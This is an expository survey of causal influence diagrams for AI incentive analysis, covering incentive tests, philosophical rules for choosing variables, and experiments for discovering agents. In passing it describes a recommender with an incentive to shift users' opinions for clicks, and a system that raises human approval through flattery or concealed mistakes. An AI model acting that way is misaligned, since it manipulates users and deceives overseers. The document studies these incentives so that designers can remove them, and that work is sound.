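# Choosing variables and granularity when modeling AI systems as causal influence diagrams

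## How incentives are read from a causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent the decision-maker's choices, the relevant parts of the world, and whatever counts as success, and its arrows show which of these influence which. Decision analysts developed the original influence diagram in the 1970s and 1980s to help people make good decisions. AI safety researchers use the causal version to analyse the incentives of AI systems. They draw a machine learning system and its surroundings, assume that training has made the system good at its task, and use the graph to work out what the system would gain by knowing or influencing. For example, before building a recommender, a company might ask whether maximising clicks gives the system a reason to change its users' opinions.

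The standard account comes from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), and *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) extends it. The formalism remains in use. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses causal influence diagrams to state its central problem, and *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) places them in a wider family of causal models of decision-making, some of which have several agents.

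Part of the method's appeal is that an analyst can identify incentives from a diagram's arrows without specifying numerical values. But someone has to decide which variables to include as nodes, and two careful people can draw the same system differently. To judge whether such differences matter, one has to know exactly how incentives are inferred from the graph.

### Variables, interventions and three kinds of node

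The diagram is based on a structural causal model, a formalism developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each variable in the model has a noise term, which represents whatever the model leaves out, and a function that computes the variable's value from the noise term and the variables with arrows into it. All the randomness comes from the noise terms, so once they are fixed, the functions determine the value of every variable.

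Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a content recommender. The system shows a user either political or apolitical posts (D). The posts affect the user's opinion (O), and both the posts and the opinion affect clicks (U). So O = f(D, noise) and U = g(D, O, noise), with a separate noise term in each equation.

An intervention sets a variable from outside the model. To intervene on O, one replaces the function f with a fixed value and leaves every other function unchanged. A softer intervention replaces f with a different function of the same inputs. Interventions can also be nested. For example, O(d) is the opinion the user would hold after seeing posts d, and U(O(d)) is the clicks that would follow if the user saw the usual posts but held that opinion. This isolates the part of the posts' effect that occurs through opinion.

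A causal influence diagram has three types of variable. The agent sets the decision nodes (here D) to maximise the expected sum of the utility nodes (here U), which have no outgoing arrows. All other variables are chance nodes (here O), which Everitt and colleagues prefer to call "structure nodes". An arrow into a chance or utility node represents causal influence, while an arrow into a decision node represents information the agent has when it chooses. The agent cannot see a chance node that has no arrow into the decision.

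The diagram is only the picture. Fill in the functions and noise distributions for every node except the decision, and the result is a structural causal influence model. The decision's missing function is the policy, the rule that maps what the agent sees to what it does. Once an agent picks a policy no blanks remain, and interventions have their ordinary meaning. (Some authors add mechanism variables, extra nodes that stand for the functions themselves.)

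### Which observations can matter

The other running example in *Agent Incentives* is a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The university wants accurate predictions and does not want the model to treat applicants differently by race or gender. In the diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, high school affects the quality of education, and education affects the eventual grade. The model takes the student's high school and gender as inputs and outputs a predicted grade. The utility is accuracy, which depends on the predicted and actual grades. By assumption, gender affects only the model's inputs.

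Does either observation help? The answer depends on whether information can flow from the observation to the utility, and the test for that is d-separation. Take any path between two variables, whichever way its arrows point, and suppose that one already knows the values of some set of variables Z. Knowing Z closes the path in these cases:

- The path contains a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C) whose middle node B is in Z. Anyone who knows B learns nothing further about C from A along this route.
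- The path contains a collider (A → B ← C), and neither B nor anything downstream of B is in Z. Colliders behave the other way round from chains and forks, because two unrelated causes become informative about each other once one knows their common effect.

Formally, a path is also closed if one of its endpoints is in Z. When Z closes every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given Z whatever functions relate each variable to its parents. Otherwise they are d-connected.

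An observation is requisite if it is d-connected to some utility node downstream of the decision, given the decision and the agent's other observations. High school is requisite because the path from it through education and grade to accuracy stays open given gender and predicted grade. Gender is nonrequisite because both of its paths to accuracy are blocked given high school and predicted grade. The direct path runs through predicted grade, which blocks it. The longer path runs from gender to predicted grade, back to high school, and then through education and grade to accuracy. Predicted grade is a collider on this path, so conditioning on it opens the path at that point, but high school is a fork that is also conditioned on, so the path is still blocked. An optimal predictor can therefore ignore gender.

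Deleting every arrow from a nonrequisite observation to the decision gives the minimal reduction of the diagram. For the grade predictor, this removes the arrow from gender and keeps the arrow from high school.

### Four incentives and their tests

Everitt and colleagues define four incentive concepts and give each a test that uses only the graph.

| Concept, for a variable X | Question | Graph passes the test if |
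|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Would the agent do better if it observed X before deciding? | X is a requisite observation once one adds an arrow from X to the decision |
| Value of control | Would the agent do better if it could choose how X gets its value? | The minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility node |
| Instrumental control incentive | Can the decision change expected utility by way of X? | The diagram has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node |
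| Response incentive | Does every optimal policy change its decision in response to some change in X? | The minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision |

Value of information and value of control are old ideas from decision analysis. Each is the maximum expected payoff with the information or control, minus the maximum without it. In Carey's example, a player bets on a fair coin and gets 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. A player who guesses without seeing the coin can expect at most 0.5. Seeing the coin first raises this to 1, so the value of information is 0.5. A player who can't see the coin but can set it to heads also gets 1, so the value of control is 0.5 too.

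In the grade example, high school has value of information and gender does not. Race has none either, even though it is at the start of the causal chain, because the model already observes high school, and in this graph race affects grades only through high school. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the choice of nodes is easier to see. It uses "observation incentive" for value of information and "intervention incentive" for value of control. In the example, a system recommends how many calories a person should eat, based on a step count. A node for estimated walking distance, calculated from the step count alone, has no value of information. A node for the person's true physical activity does, even though the system cannot measure it, because the concept also covers variables the agent cannot observe.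 The only restriction is that X cannot be downstream of the decision, because an arrow from X to the decision would then create a cycle.

The fuller version of the recommender illustrates value of control. It has a node for the user's original opinions and another for a model of those opinions, which the system consults before choosing posts. The original opinions and the posts together produce the influenced opinions, which affect clicks. Every node except the decision leads to clicks, so all of them pass the test for value of control, including the original opinions, which the system cannot change because they were in place before it acted. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) object to the concept on these grounds in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*. Under this concept, a chess program always has an incentive for its opponent to resign immediately, even when it has no way to make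 that happen.

The instrumental control incentive repairs this by considering only influence the agent has. Its definition, which uses the nested expression from earlier, holds the agent's observations fixed and compares expected utility under an optimal policy with expected utility when X alone takes the value it would have had under some other decision d. If the two differ for every optimal policy, the incentive is present. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, suggest picturing two copies of the decision, one that affects the world only through X and another that affects it in every other way. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if the first copy makes a difference to utility. If X leads to no utility node, there is no incentive on it, even if a policy reliably changes X as a side effect.

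In the recommender, influenced opinions and clicks lie on a path from posts to utility, while the original opinions and the model of them do not. The diagram therefore allows for the possibility that the system will shape opinions to get clicks, perhaps because it can more easily predict what an emotional user will click on. Everitt and colleagues propose changing the system's utility to the number of clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's preferences. Then no arrow runs from influenced opinions to utility, and the incentive on opinions disappears. However, the predictions must be about the original user, because a click model trained on people whose opinions had already shifted would bring the effect back. Carey and colleagues add a more general warning that matters when choosing nodes. The absence of an incentive on X means little in practice if another variable in the system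 is a proxy for X, because an incentive on the proxy can produce the same behaviour.

Response incentives concern the changes upstream of a decision that an optimal agent would react to. A policy responds to X if, for some setting of the noise, an intervention on X changes the decision. The policy itself stays fixed, so the intervention can change the decision only by changing the policy's inputs. Designers sometimes want this incentive, since an AI system ought to respond to its shutdown button. In the grade example they do not want it. By the graphical test, there is a response incentive on race, because race affects the prediction through high school, but not on gender, because the minimal reduction removes the arrow from gender to the prediction. A predictor violates counterfactual fairness, an existing standard, if changing a person's sensitive attribute would change the prediction.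 Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy violates this standard exactly when there is a response incentive on the attribute. A predictor that used gender would also be unfair, but the task gives no incentive to use it.

Race therefore has a response incentive but no value of information. If the university stops showing the model the high school, the response incentive disappears because the predictor no longer has any way to respond to race, but race gains value of information because the predictor would now benefit from learning it. Someone who checked only one of the two concepts could misjudge either design.

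### A graph that admits an incentive and a model that has one

The definitions apply to a model whose functions and probabilities are specified, while the tests in the table use only the graph. A graph "admits" an incentive if at least one choice of functions and probabilities produces that incentive.

Two models of the small recommender can have the same diagram but different incentives, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a moderate user clicks on a political post 30 per cent of the time, a polarised user does so 60 per cent of the time, and both click on an apolitical post 40 per cent of the time. Suppose also that political posts polarise the user and apolitical posts leave the user moderate. The best policy is then to show political posts, which gives 0.6 expected clicks rather than 0.4. If the system showed those posts but the user had the opinion that apolitical posts would have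 produced, expected clicks would fall to 0.3, so this model has an instrumental control incentive on opinion. If we change only the function for opinion, so that the user stays moderate whatever the system shows, the best policy is to show apolitical posts, at 0.4 expected clicks. The choice of posts then has no effect on opinion, and the incentive is gone. The diagram is the same in both cases because an arrow from posts to opinion permits an effect without requiring one.

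The tests are sound, so an incentive they rule out is absent from every filled-in model of the graph. They are also complete, so if a test fails to rule out an incentive, at least one filled-in model has it. But the completeness proofs construct a convenient model to show this. For the instrumental control incentive, every node on the path from decision to utility copies the node before it, and all other variables stay at zero. The real system may not resemble that model, so it may lack an incentive that the test fails to rule out.

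If a graph does not admit an incentive, the system is guaranteed not to have it, and that guarantee is as strong as one's confidence in the missing arrows. A graph that admits the incentive shows only that the arrows alone do not rule it out. An analyst who draws an extra arrow out of caution can therefore lose the guarantee even though the system has not changed. The tests also do not measure an incentive's strength, so they cannot rank weak incentives below strong ones.

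### One decision, independent noise

All four tests assume that the diagram contains a single decision. This includes supervised learning, contextual bandits (systems that make one choice per situation, with feedback), and the choice of a whole policy for a longer task, if that choice is treated as a single act. For diagrams with several decisions, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two workarounds. One holds all the other decisions to fixed policies, which is unrealistic where those policies would adapt. The other treats all the decision rules together as one decision, which hides which of the original decisions an incentive belongs to. Carey reports a complete test for value of information when a single agent forgets nothing that is still useful to it, but as of 2024 there was no complete test for agents that do forget such things.

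The tests also assume that the noise terms are independent of one another, so any cause shared by two variables in the diagram needs its own node. In the fuller recommender example, the user's original opinions affect both the system's model of those opinions and the influenced opinions that drive clicks. If an analyst removes the node for original opinions without adding an arrow in its place, the only remaining path from the model to clicks runs through the decision about which posts to show. The d-separation test then wrongly finds that the model is useless for choosing posts. The error arises because the noise terms for the model and the influenced opinions now share a hidden cause, which violates the independence assumption.

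### Why the arrows have to be causal

An ordinary influence diagram can be good for making decisions and still give the wrong incentives, because several causal stories can fit the same data. Carey uses the example of a sprinkler and a lawn. The sprinkler works half the time, and sprinkler and grass agree (working and healthy, or broken and unhealthy) 90 per cent of the time. Someone who finds healthy grass can therefore be 90 per cent sure that the sprinkler works, but transplanting healthy grass onto the lawn leaves the chance at 50 per cent. A graph with an arrow from sprinkler to grass and one with the arrow reversed fit the data equally well, but only the first correctly predicts what transplanting does.

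An appendix to *Agent Incentives* applies this point to incentives by comparing two diagrams, each with a decision, a variable X and a utility. X affects the utility in the accurate diagram, but the alternative lacks that arrow. The two still give identical probabilities for all the variables under every policy the agent could adopt. For example, suppose the decision is 0 or 1 and X copies it. The utility equals X in the accurate model and copies the decision directly in the alternative. Now suppose something outside the model could set X to 2. This would raise the utility to 2 in the accurate model and leave it unchanged in the alternative. Only the accurate diagram gives X positive value of control and an instrumental control incentive.

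A second pair of diagrams in the same appendix does this for response incentives. The accurate diagram has an arrow from Y to X, and Y can influence the decision only through X. The inaccurate diagram reverses that arrow. The probabilities again agree under every policy, but the inaccurate diagram has no directed path from Y to the decision, so it rules out a response incentive on Y. The inaccurate diagrams in both pairs satisfy a weaker notion of causality that the decision theorists David Heckerman and Ross Shachter proposed in the 1990s, so a competent analyst might well have drawn them. Of the four concepts, only value of information can be tested without causal arrows, because it depends only on which variables are evidence for which others.

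An analyst therefore cannot determine which diagram is correct by trying out policies and recording what happens. The arrows have to come from interventions on the other variables or from knowledge of how the system works. Everitt and colleagues find the second source somewhat reassuring, because the designers of an AI system choose what it sees and what it is rewarded for, and many arrows follow from those choices. This helps with the arrows around the decision and the utility, but much less with the arrows between variables that describe the user's mental state.

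### What the analyst has to choose

Before any test can run, someone has to settle at least these questions:

- Which parts of the system and its surroundings get a node? "Opinion" could be one variable, or twenty, or absent.
- Which values can each variable take? The user's opinion might be moderate or polarised, or a position on a hundred-point scale.
- How much behaviour counts as one step? The recommender's decision could be a single post, an evening's feed or a month of feeds.
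- Whose decision is it? The decision node might stand for the deployed recommender, for the training process that produced it, or for the company that runs both.

The modeler is increasingly an AI system itself. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) describes a method in which a language model agent draws a causal influence diagram of its task, uses it to guide its actions, and revises it based on what happens. Formal rules exist for parts of the modeling. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives a procedure for placing utility nodes, which it calls value nodes. A variable gets a value node if and only if it contributes value of its own, apart from its effects on other variables. But the procedure starts from a graph of the other variables, so the modeler must choose those first.

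An analyst can turn one diagram into another through four basic changes. The theory of causal abstraction, which compares finer and coarser models of the same system, addresses whether a change preserves what matters.

- To merge is to join several nodes into one. In the grade example, education → grade → accuracy becomes academic performance → accuracy.
- To split is to divide one node into several. The recommender's opinion node becomes two, political views and taste in entertainment, each with an arrow from posts and an arrow to clicks.
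- To omit is to leave a node out. Posts → opinion → clicks becomes posts → clicks. The effect is still there, inside the single arrow, but nobody can now ask whether there is an incentive on opinion.
- To unroll is to draw a repeated process as separate copies, one for each time step. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, draw a one-step decision process in which a state, S1, informs an action, A1. Unrolled for another step, S1 and A1 lead to a new state, S2, which informs a new action, A2. A process that loops back on itself has to take this form, because the graph allows no cycles.

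## Philosophical rules for good causal variables

Philosophers and statisticians debated how to choose variables before anyone drew causal influence diagrams of AI systems. Many of them hold that no rule identifies a single correct set of variables for a system, but that general rules can show that a particular set is bad.

Halpern and Hitchcock (2010) defend this position in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, which examines whether one particular event caused another, such as whether faulty brakes caused a certain crash. They accept that the choice of variables is partly subjective. But once a modeler has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations correctly predict the effects of intervening on them. A bad choice therefore shows up as equations that are inaccurate, misleading or incomplete. A lawyer who blames the brakes should be able to defend the model's variables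 on these grounds, and the opposing lawyer should know which criticisms of them are fair.

### Rules for a set of variables

Variables should be logically independent, so that the value of one never settles the value of another by definition. Suppose one variable records whether Martha says hello and another records whether she says hello loudly. The model then allows an intervention that makes her say hello loudly without saying hello, which is meaningless. A recommender diagram breaks this rule if it has a node for "engagement", defined as clicks plus viewing time, alongside nodes for clicks and viewing time.

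A variable's values must be mutually exclusive. In Halpern and Hitchcock's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. A model with one variable for whose rock hits, with the values "Suzy's" and "Billy's", cannot represent both rocks hitting the bottle or both missing. As a result, it wrongly implies that Suzy's throw did not cause the bottle to shatter. Giving each rock its own yes-or-no variable solves the problem. A node for the user's state with the values "informed" and "entertained" has the same fault, because a user can be both.

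How many values a variable needs depends on what else is in the model. Suppose a front door is stuck and only a hard push will open it. To model whether the door opens, a variable with two values (hard push or not) is enough. If the model also includes a burglar alarm that goes off at any push, the variable needs three values (no push, normal push, hard push), because the difference between no push and a normal push affects the alarm but not the door.

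A variable can also presuppose something that another variable treats as open. Suppose a variable records whether Jones dies just before his 80th birthday or lives on. Neither value applies if Jones was never born, so the variable can't be used to test whether his birth caused his death. Similarly, "satisfied or dissatisfied with the answer" presupposes that the user read the answer. If a modeler adds a node for whether the user read it, the satisfaction variable needs a third value for users who didn't.

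In Halpern and Hitchcock's last example, which concerns time, a careless camper will go camping in early June unless there is a forest fire in May, and if he goes, he will start a fire. With a single yes-or-no variable for fire, the equations contradict each other, because he camps only if there is no fire, and there is a fire if he camps. A variable with the values "none", "May" and "June" allows a consistent solution, but it implies that starting a fire in June would make him go camping beforehand. Separate variables for May and June avoid both problems. A recommender has the same structure, because opinions affect which posts the system shows and posts affect opinions, so the fuller diagram in *Agent Incentives* has one node for original opinions and another for influenced opinions.

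### When setting a variable has no single effect

A variable can satisfy all these rules and still be unsuitable, because there may be several ways to set it that lead to different results. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, illustrate this with cholesterol. Researchers once measured total cholesterol and concluded that it caused heart disease. But the total has two components: LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. The example uses these hypothetical probabilities:

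| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

When a doctor sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium, the probability of heart disease becomes 0.1 if the treatment raises HDL and lowers LDL, and 0.8 if it does the opposite. The rate in the whole population is about 0.48, given the frequencies that Spirtes and Scheines assume, so the same intervention could greatly reduce or greatly increase the risk. Observational data don't settle which effect it will have, because the rate of about 0.61 among people who already have medium cholesterol is an average over the two mixtures of HDL and LDL as they occur in the population.

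A randomised trial would hide the problem, because it would produce one definite number that depended on the diet or drug the researchers happened to use. No one could tell this from the results. Spirtes and Scheines think it would be more honest to report the whole range, assign probabilities to the possible mixtures, or answer "can't tell".

In a second version of the example, heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, with a probability of 0.1 when the total is low, 0.3 when it is medium and 0.8 when it is high. Both ways of reaching medium give 0.3, so the effect on heart disease is determinate. The effect on a different disease that depends on HDL alone is still ambiguous, so a variable is ambiguous only relative to a particular effect.

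Dong turns this into a general test in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*. An intervention on X is well-defined for studying Y if X has a sufficiently determinate effect on Y under ideal interventions, and if researchers can work out that effect from the intervention they have. In the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causation, an ideal intervention takes control of X away from its usual causes, affects Y only through X, and shares no causes with Y. Woodward and others hold that a variable is suitable as a cause only if well-defined interventions on it exist.

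Some statisticians, including Paul Holland, have proposed a stricter rule that only treatments, such as drugs and diets, can be causes, not attributes of a person. This would remove "user opinion" from every recommender diagram. Dong rejects the rule because scientists routinely and successfully treat physical and psychological attributes as causes.

Dong also distinguishes several sources of ambiguity, which call for different remedies. Total cholesterol is an aggregate, so the remedy is to replace it with its components. In other cases the effect varies with the context. Two habitats with equal biodiversity can differ in stability because their species interact differently, but biodiversity may still have a well-defined effect among habitats where the interactions are similar. A third kind comes from disputed concepts, and Dong's example is race. People who disagree about whether race is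 biological or social will disagree about what it would mean to change someone's race. "Human approval" has a milder version of this problem, since it can mean that someone pressed a thumbs-up button or that they would endorse the result after careful thought.

### How fine a variable should be

Proportionality is the rule that one should describe a cause in just enough detail to capture what makes a difference to the effect. In an example from *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, a 32-pound picture falls off the wall because its support can hold only 20 pounds. According to the rule, the cause is that the picture weighs more than 20 pounds. The exact weight of 32 pounds is too specific to be the cause. The philosopher Stephen Yablo used proportionality to argue that mental causes sometimes exclude the lower-level physical ones. Woodward uses a modified version to choose between candidate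 variables for a given effect.

Suppose users click more once their views pass some threshold of extremity, and other differences in their views don't affect clicks. By proportionality, the opinion node should then have two values rather than a hundred-point scale. But *Mental Effects* (2024) notes that most discussions are about how finely to describe the causes of a given effect, and it addresses the reverse question of how finely to describe the effects of a given cause. In a recommender, opinion is both a cause of clicks and an effect of posts, so both questions apply to the opinion node, and their answers can differ. Two values may be enough to predict clicks, but a modeler needs many more to see how posts gradually shift opinion below the threshold.

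Proportionality is harder to apply to differences with small effects. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* examines whether Woodward's theory ever recommends lossy compression, which means discarding distinctions whose effect on the outcome is real but insignificant. Almost any difference in opinion probably changes clicking a little, so a strict reading of proportionality would keep nearly all of them. To discard some, a modeler needs a way to judge how much each one matters, such as how much it would change the best decision.

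Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that Woodward's account places too few constraints on variables to explain why high-level explanations are sometimes best. Depending on which variables one allows, she says, the account either gives no reason to prefer them to low-level explanations or favors explanations that are too abstract. The second problem arises in a recommender if a modeler defines a variable with two values, "in a state that leads to a click" and "not in such a state". This variable matches the effect perfectly but gives no useful information about the user. The modeler can exclude it by requiring that people be able to measure and set a variable without referring to the effect, but this requirement does not come from proportionality.

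### Different variables for the same system

Even requiring that people can set each variable separately may not identify the right variables. Spirtes's *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* describes two particles whose positions, P1 and P2, do not affect each other. The variables C = 2P1 + P2 and D = P1 + 2P2 describe the same system without losing information, because one can calculate both positions from C and D.

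However, the two descriptions differ on what counts as an intervention on a single variable. Suppose P1 is 2 and P2 is 3, so that C is 7 and D is 8. Moving the first particle to 0 changes only P1 in the original description, but in the mixed description it changes C to 3 and D to 6. Similarly, changing C while keeping D fixed means moving both particles. Spirtes applies the same kind of translation to a system in which A affects B but B does not affect A. In equilibrium, each of the mixed variables depends on the other. A causal influence diagram allows no cycles, so it could represent the original description of this system but not the mixed one.

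For particles, physics gives a reason to prefer the original variables. Changing C alone requires adjusting both particles at the same instant, and nothing could do that reliably because they are in different places. Spirtes doubts that this reasoning helps in psychology or economics. A person's IQ and personality do not occupy separate places, and neither do a country's inflation and GDP. We also don't usually know in advance which variable a law or a therapy will change.

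*Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) extends the result to linear structural equation models in general. It also examines how far being able to intervene, or preferring simpler systems, can help select the variables. The title refers to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" to apply to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to other things if they are blue. The word seems artificial to us, but "green" would seem just as artificial to someone who had grown up with "grue". Eberhardt argues that equivalent sets of variables are quite generally difficult to tell apart, even though Spirtes's example may look contrived.

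A user's opinions raise the same difficulty. One analyst might use nodes for views on tax and views on immigration, while another might use nodes for the average of the two and the gap between them. An article about tax might change one variable in the first diagram and two in the second, while a campaign that moves people to the right on everything might change two in the first and one in the second. This is less of a problem for the software around the user. Engineers can usually change a reward function without changing the system's inputs, which is a practical reason to treat the two as separate variables.

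### Whether more detail can keep reversing a verdict

Even if no set of variables is final, adding detail might bring the verdicts closer to the truth, as the bottle example suggests. In a model with variables only for the two throws and the bottle, both throws count as causes. When variables are added for whether each rock hits, only Suzy's throw counts. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that extra variables affect a verdict only when they change the pattern of paths. Here, the added variables create a new path from Suzy's throw through her hit to Billy's failure to hit an intact bottle.

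In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, Halpern (2018) concludes that adding more variables can keep reversing the verdict forever. This can happen even when every addition is conservative, meaning that it preserves all the relations between the variables already in the model.

The proof uses a standard definition of actual causation that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl. Roughly, A caused B if B would have been different without A, possibly with some other variables set to values they did not actually have. Halpern starts with two unrelated events, A and B, that both occur. He then adds a variable X, which is normally 1, and has B fail to occur if X is 0 and A does not occur. A and B are still unrelated when X is 1, but B depends on A when X is set to 0, so A now counts as a cause of B. Next, he adds a variable Y that copies X, and arranges the equations so that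 this imagined case no longer satisfies the definition. A then stops counting as a cause, and he can repeat the two steps indefinitely.

Restricting the analysis to normal circumstances stops the alternation. Most people would deny that a bodyguard saved someone's life by putting an antidote in coffee that nobody had poisoned, because the case in which the antidote matters is abnormal. Halpern therefore considers only cases at least as normal as what actually happened. He also assumes that it is abnormal for any added variable to depart from the value its equation gives. Under these conditions, conservative additions can turn a single event from a cause into a non-cause, but they can never turn it back. Halpern admits that his assumption about added variables is strong, but argues that if a feature mattered in ordinary circumstances, people would probably have noticed it already.

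This theorem shows that preserving every known relation between the old variables is not enough to preserve every causal verdict about them. It is about actual causation, so it doesn't establish that verdicts about incentives can alternate in the same way.

### Applying the rules to AI systems

Kenton and colleagues, whose method for detecting agents starts from a list of variables, offer advice on choosing them. Each variable should represent something the modeler cares about, either because an agent could use it to influence the world or because it is valuable in itself. It should be completely clear how to measure and intervene on the variable. Its values should cover every possibility without overlapping. The variables should also be logically independent, a rule from Halpern and Hitchcock.

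Kenton and colleagues also give advice specific to modeling agents. Mechanism variables, like other variables, must have a clear intervention. For human approval, the modeler should be able to say what it would mean to change how people judge a system's outputs, as well as what it would mean to change one judgment. They also warn against drawing a policy, which is a mechanism variable, as an ordinary variable. An earlier diagram did this, and readers could have concluded that the agent observed something it did not. They distinguish utilities from variables that are only useful for obtaining utility. If the link between such a variable and the utility is cut, the agent will stop responding to changes in that variable alone.

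They consider the level of detail especially important but give no rule for choosing it, noting only that it may affect whether a model appears to contain an agent.

The table below applies the main requirements to three variables that often appear in discussions of AI incentives.

| Candidate node | Can one measure it? | Can one set it? | Is there only one way to set it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User opinion | Indirectly, for example with a survey | Only by influencing the user | No. Evidence, fear and social pressure can all produce the same opinion |
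| Engagement | Yes, once one has defined it | Partly, by changing what the user sees | No. People may stay because they are enjoying themselves or because they are angry |
| Human approval | A rating is easy to measure, but a considered judgment is not | One can overwrite a rating, but can only influence a judgment | No. Good work, flattery and concealed mistakes can all raise it |

None of the three passes completely, but they can still be useful. If a system's reward is the rating it receives, every way of raising the rating has the same effect on the reward, so "human approval", understood as the rating, is well-defined for asking what the system has an incentive to influence. But it is not well-defined for asking whether a higher rating leaves the user better off, since that depends on whether the rating rose through good work or flattery. To study both questions, an analyst could use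 separate nodes for the quality of the work, the rater's beliefs about it and the recorded rating.

If the designers reward the system for a weighted sum of clicks and viewing time, and the analyst defines engagement as the same sum, engagement is just another name for the utility and should not have its own node. The analyst could define opinion as the answer to a certain survey question after 30 days. That is easy to measure, but it may miss the changes in outlook that made opinion worth including.

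### Do the rules suit optimizers?

One objection to these rules is that they conflict. Engagement is easy to measure partly because it lumps different things together. Splitting it makes the interventions clearer but complicates the diagram. Dong accepts that there is usually such a trade-off, since coarse variables are often easier to measure and apply to more cases. Two analysts could therefore take all the rules seriously and still produce different diagrams.

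A more serious objection is that philosophers developed the rules to explain events and estimate effects, for which it is often reasonable to concentrate on normal circumstances. Dong accepts an ambiguous variable if its effect is fairly uniform in normal contexts, and Halpern obtains stability by setting abnormal cases aside. An AI system that optimizes strongly may seek out abnormal cases because they score higher on its objective. For example, a company paid to bring patients' total cholesterol to medium as cheaply as possible would choose the cheapest drug. If that drug lowers HDL and leaves LDL high, the patients' risk of heart disease will be 0.8, even if every previous trial used a diet that reduced it to 0.1. Similarly, approval might be a good sign of quality among existing systems but a poor one for a system that has found flattery easier than good work.

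But incentive analysis needs rules about interventions because its definitions depend on them. To test for an instrumental control incentive on X, one asks what utility the agent would get if X took the value it would have had under a different decision. If the answer depends on how X came to have that value, the question is incomplete. Suppose a diagram shows diet affecting total cholesterol, which in turn affects heart disease. Two diets can produce the same total but different risks, so the diagram is wrong. The modeler could add an arrow from diet to heart disease, but the diagram would then show part of the effect bypassing cholesterol, when all of it passes through LDL and HDL. Replacing total cholesterol with separate nodes for LDL and HDL avoids this error.

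The objection about optimizers is therefore a reason to apply the rule about ambiguity more strictly. The modeler has to check that all the ways the system could set a variable, including strange ones, have similar effects, and should not rely on Halpern's assumption about normality to exclude any of them.

The rules also conflict less often than they first appear to. Logical independence and non-overlapping values do not conflict with any other rule, and a diagram that lacks them is defective. The trade-offs are mostly about the level of detail, which depends on the model's purpose. Woodward argues that this dependence does not make causal claims subjective, because once people fix the goal of an inquiry, the system itself determines which variables serve that goal. An analyst worried about political manipulation and one worried about addiction could then have good reasons to choose different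 nodes for the same recommender.

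## Testing the choice of variables by experiment

Philosophical rules can help an analyst spot a bad variable, but they don't show whether a node drawn as a decision really is one. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) say that modelers often assume it is, and that this has led to mistakes in safety analysis. They think a diagram's labels and arrows should come from interventions, or at least from ones that someone could carry out in principle.

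"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would charge something else if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Telling the two apart requires changing the world and seeing which one responds, because observation alone would show each doing the best possible thing for some outcome.

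### The mouse on the ice

A mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right (D). The floor is icy, so with probability 0.25 the mouse slips and ends up on the side it didn't choose. Its new position is X. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and in the left square otherwise, and the utility (U) is 1 if the mouse gets it and 0 if not. The diagram is D → X → U.

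The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it goes right, and 0.3 if it goes left. Its best choice depends on the iciness and the cheese's usual location, but neither has a node in this diagram. Kenton and colleagues therefore give every ordinary variable a mechanism variable. The mechanism of D is the mouse's policy, the mechanism of X is the slip probability, and the mechanism of U is the probability that the cheese is on the right. A mechanized graph, or mechanism graph, contains both kinds of variable and can have arrows between the mechanisms.

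| Slip probability | Cheese on the right | Success if the mouse goes right | Success if it goes left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.5 | Any | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |

Changing the slip probability alone can change the best policy, and so can moving the cheese alone. Arrows therefore run from both mechanisms to the policy.

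Intervening on a mechanism is a different experiment from intervening on an ordinary variable. Suppose an experimenter puts the mouse on the grid repeatedly, and the mouse learns only from earlier rounds. To intervene on the mechanism of X, the experimenter changes the ice in every round, waits until the mouse has finished learning, and records how it then behaves. To intervene on X itself, the experimenter waits until the mouse has finished learning, then picks it up in a single round and puts it down on the left. The mouse's policy stays the same because nothing in the earlier rounds warned it of this.

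### From experiments to labels

The first of three algorithms finds the arrows. To test for an arrow from W to V, the experimenter holds every other variable fixed, changes W, and checks whether the distribution of V changes. Repeating this for every pair of variables, including the mechanism variables, gives the whole graph.

For the mouse, this produces the two arrows into the policy, but they are there for different reasons. The mouse wants the cheese for its own sake, and it cares about the ice only because slipping affects whether it gets the cheese. The algorithm separates these cases by marking some arrows between mechanisms as terminal. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it passes two tests:

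- V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism when the variables directly downstream of W ignore W. In that case W matters for its own sake.
- V's mechanism stops responding when the variables directly downstream of V ignore V. In that case V was adapting because of what it could bring about.

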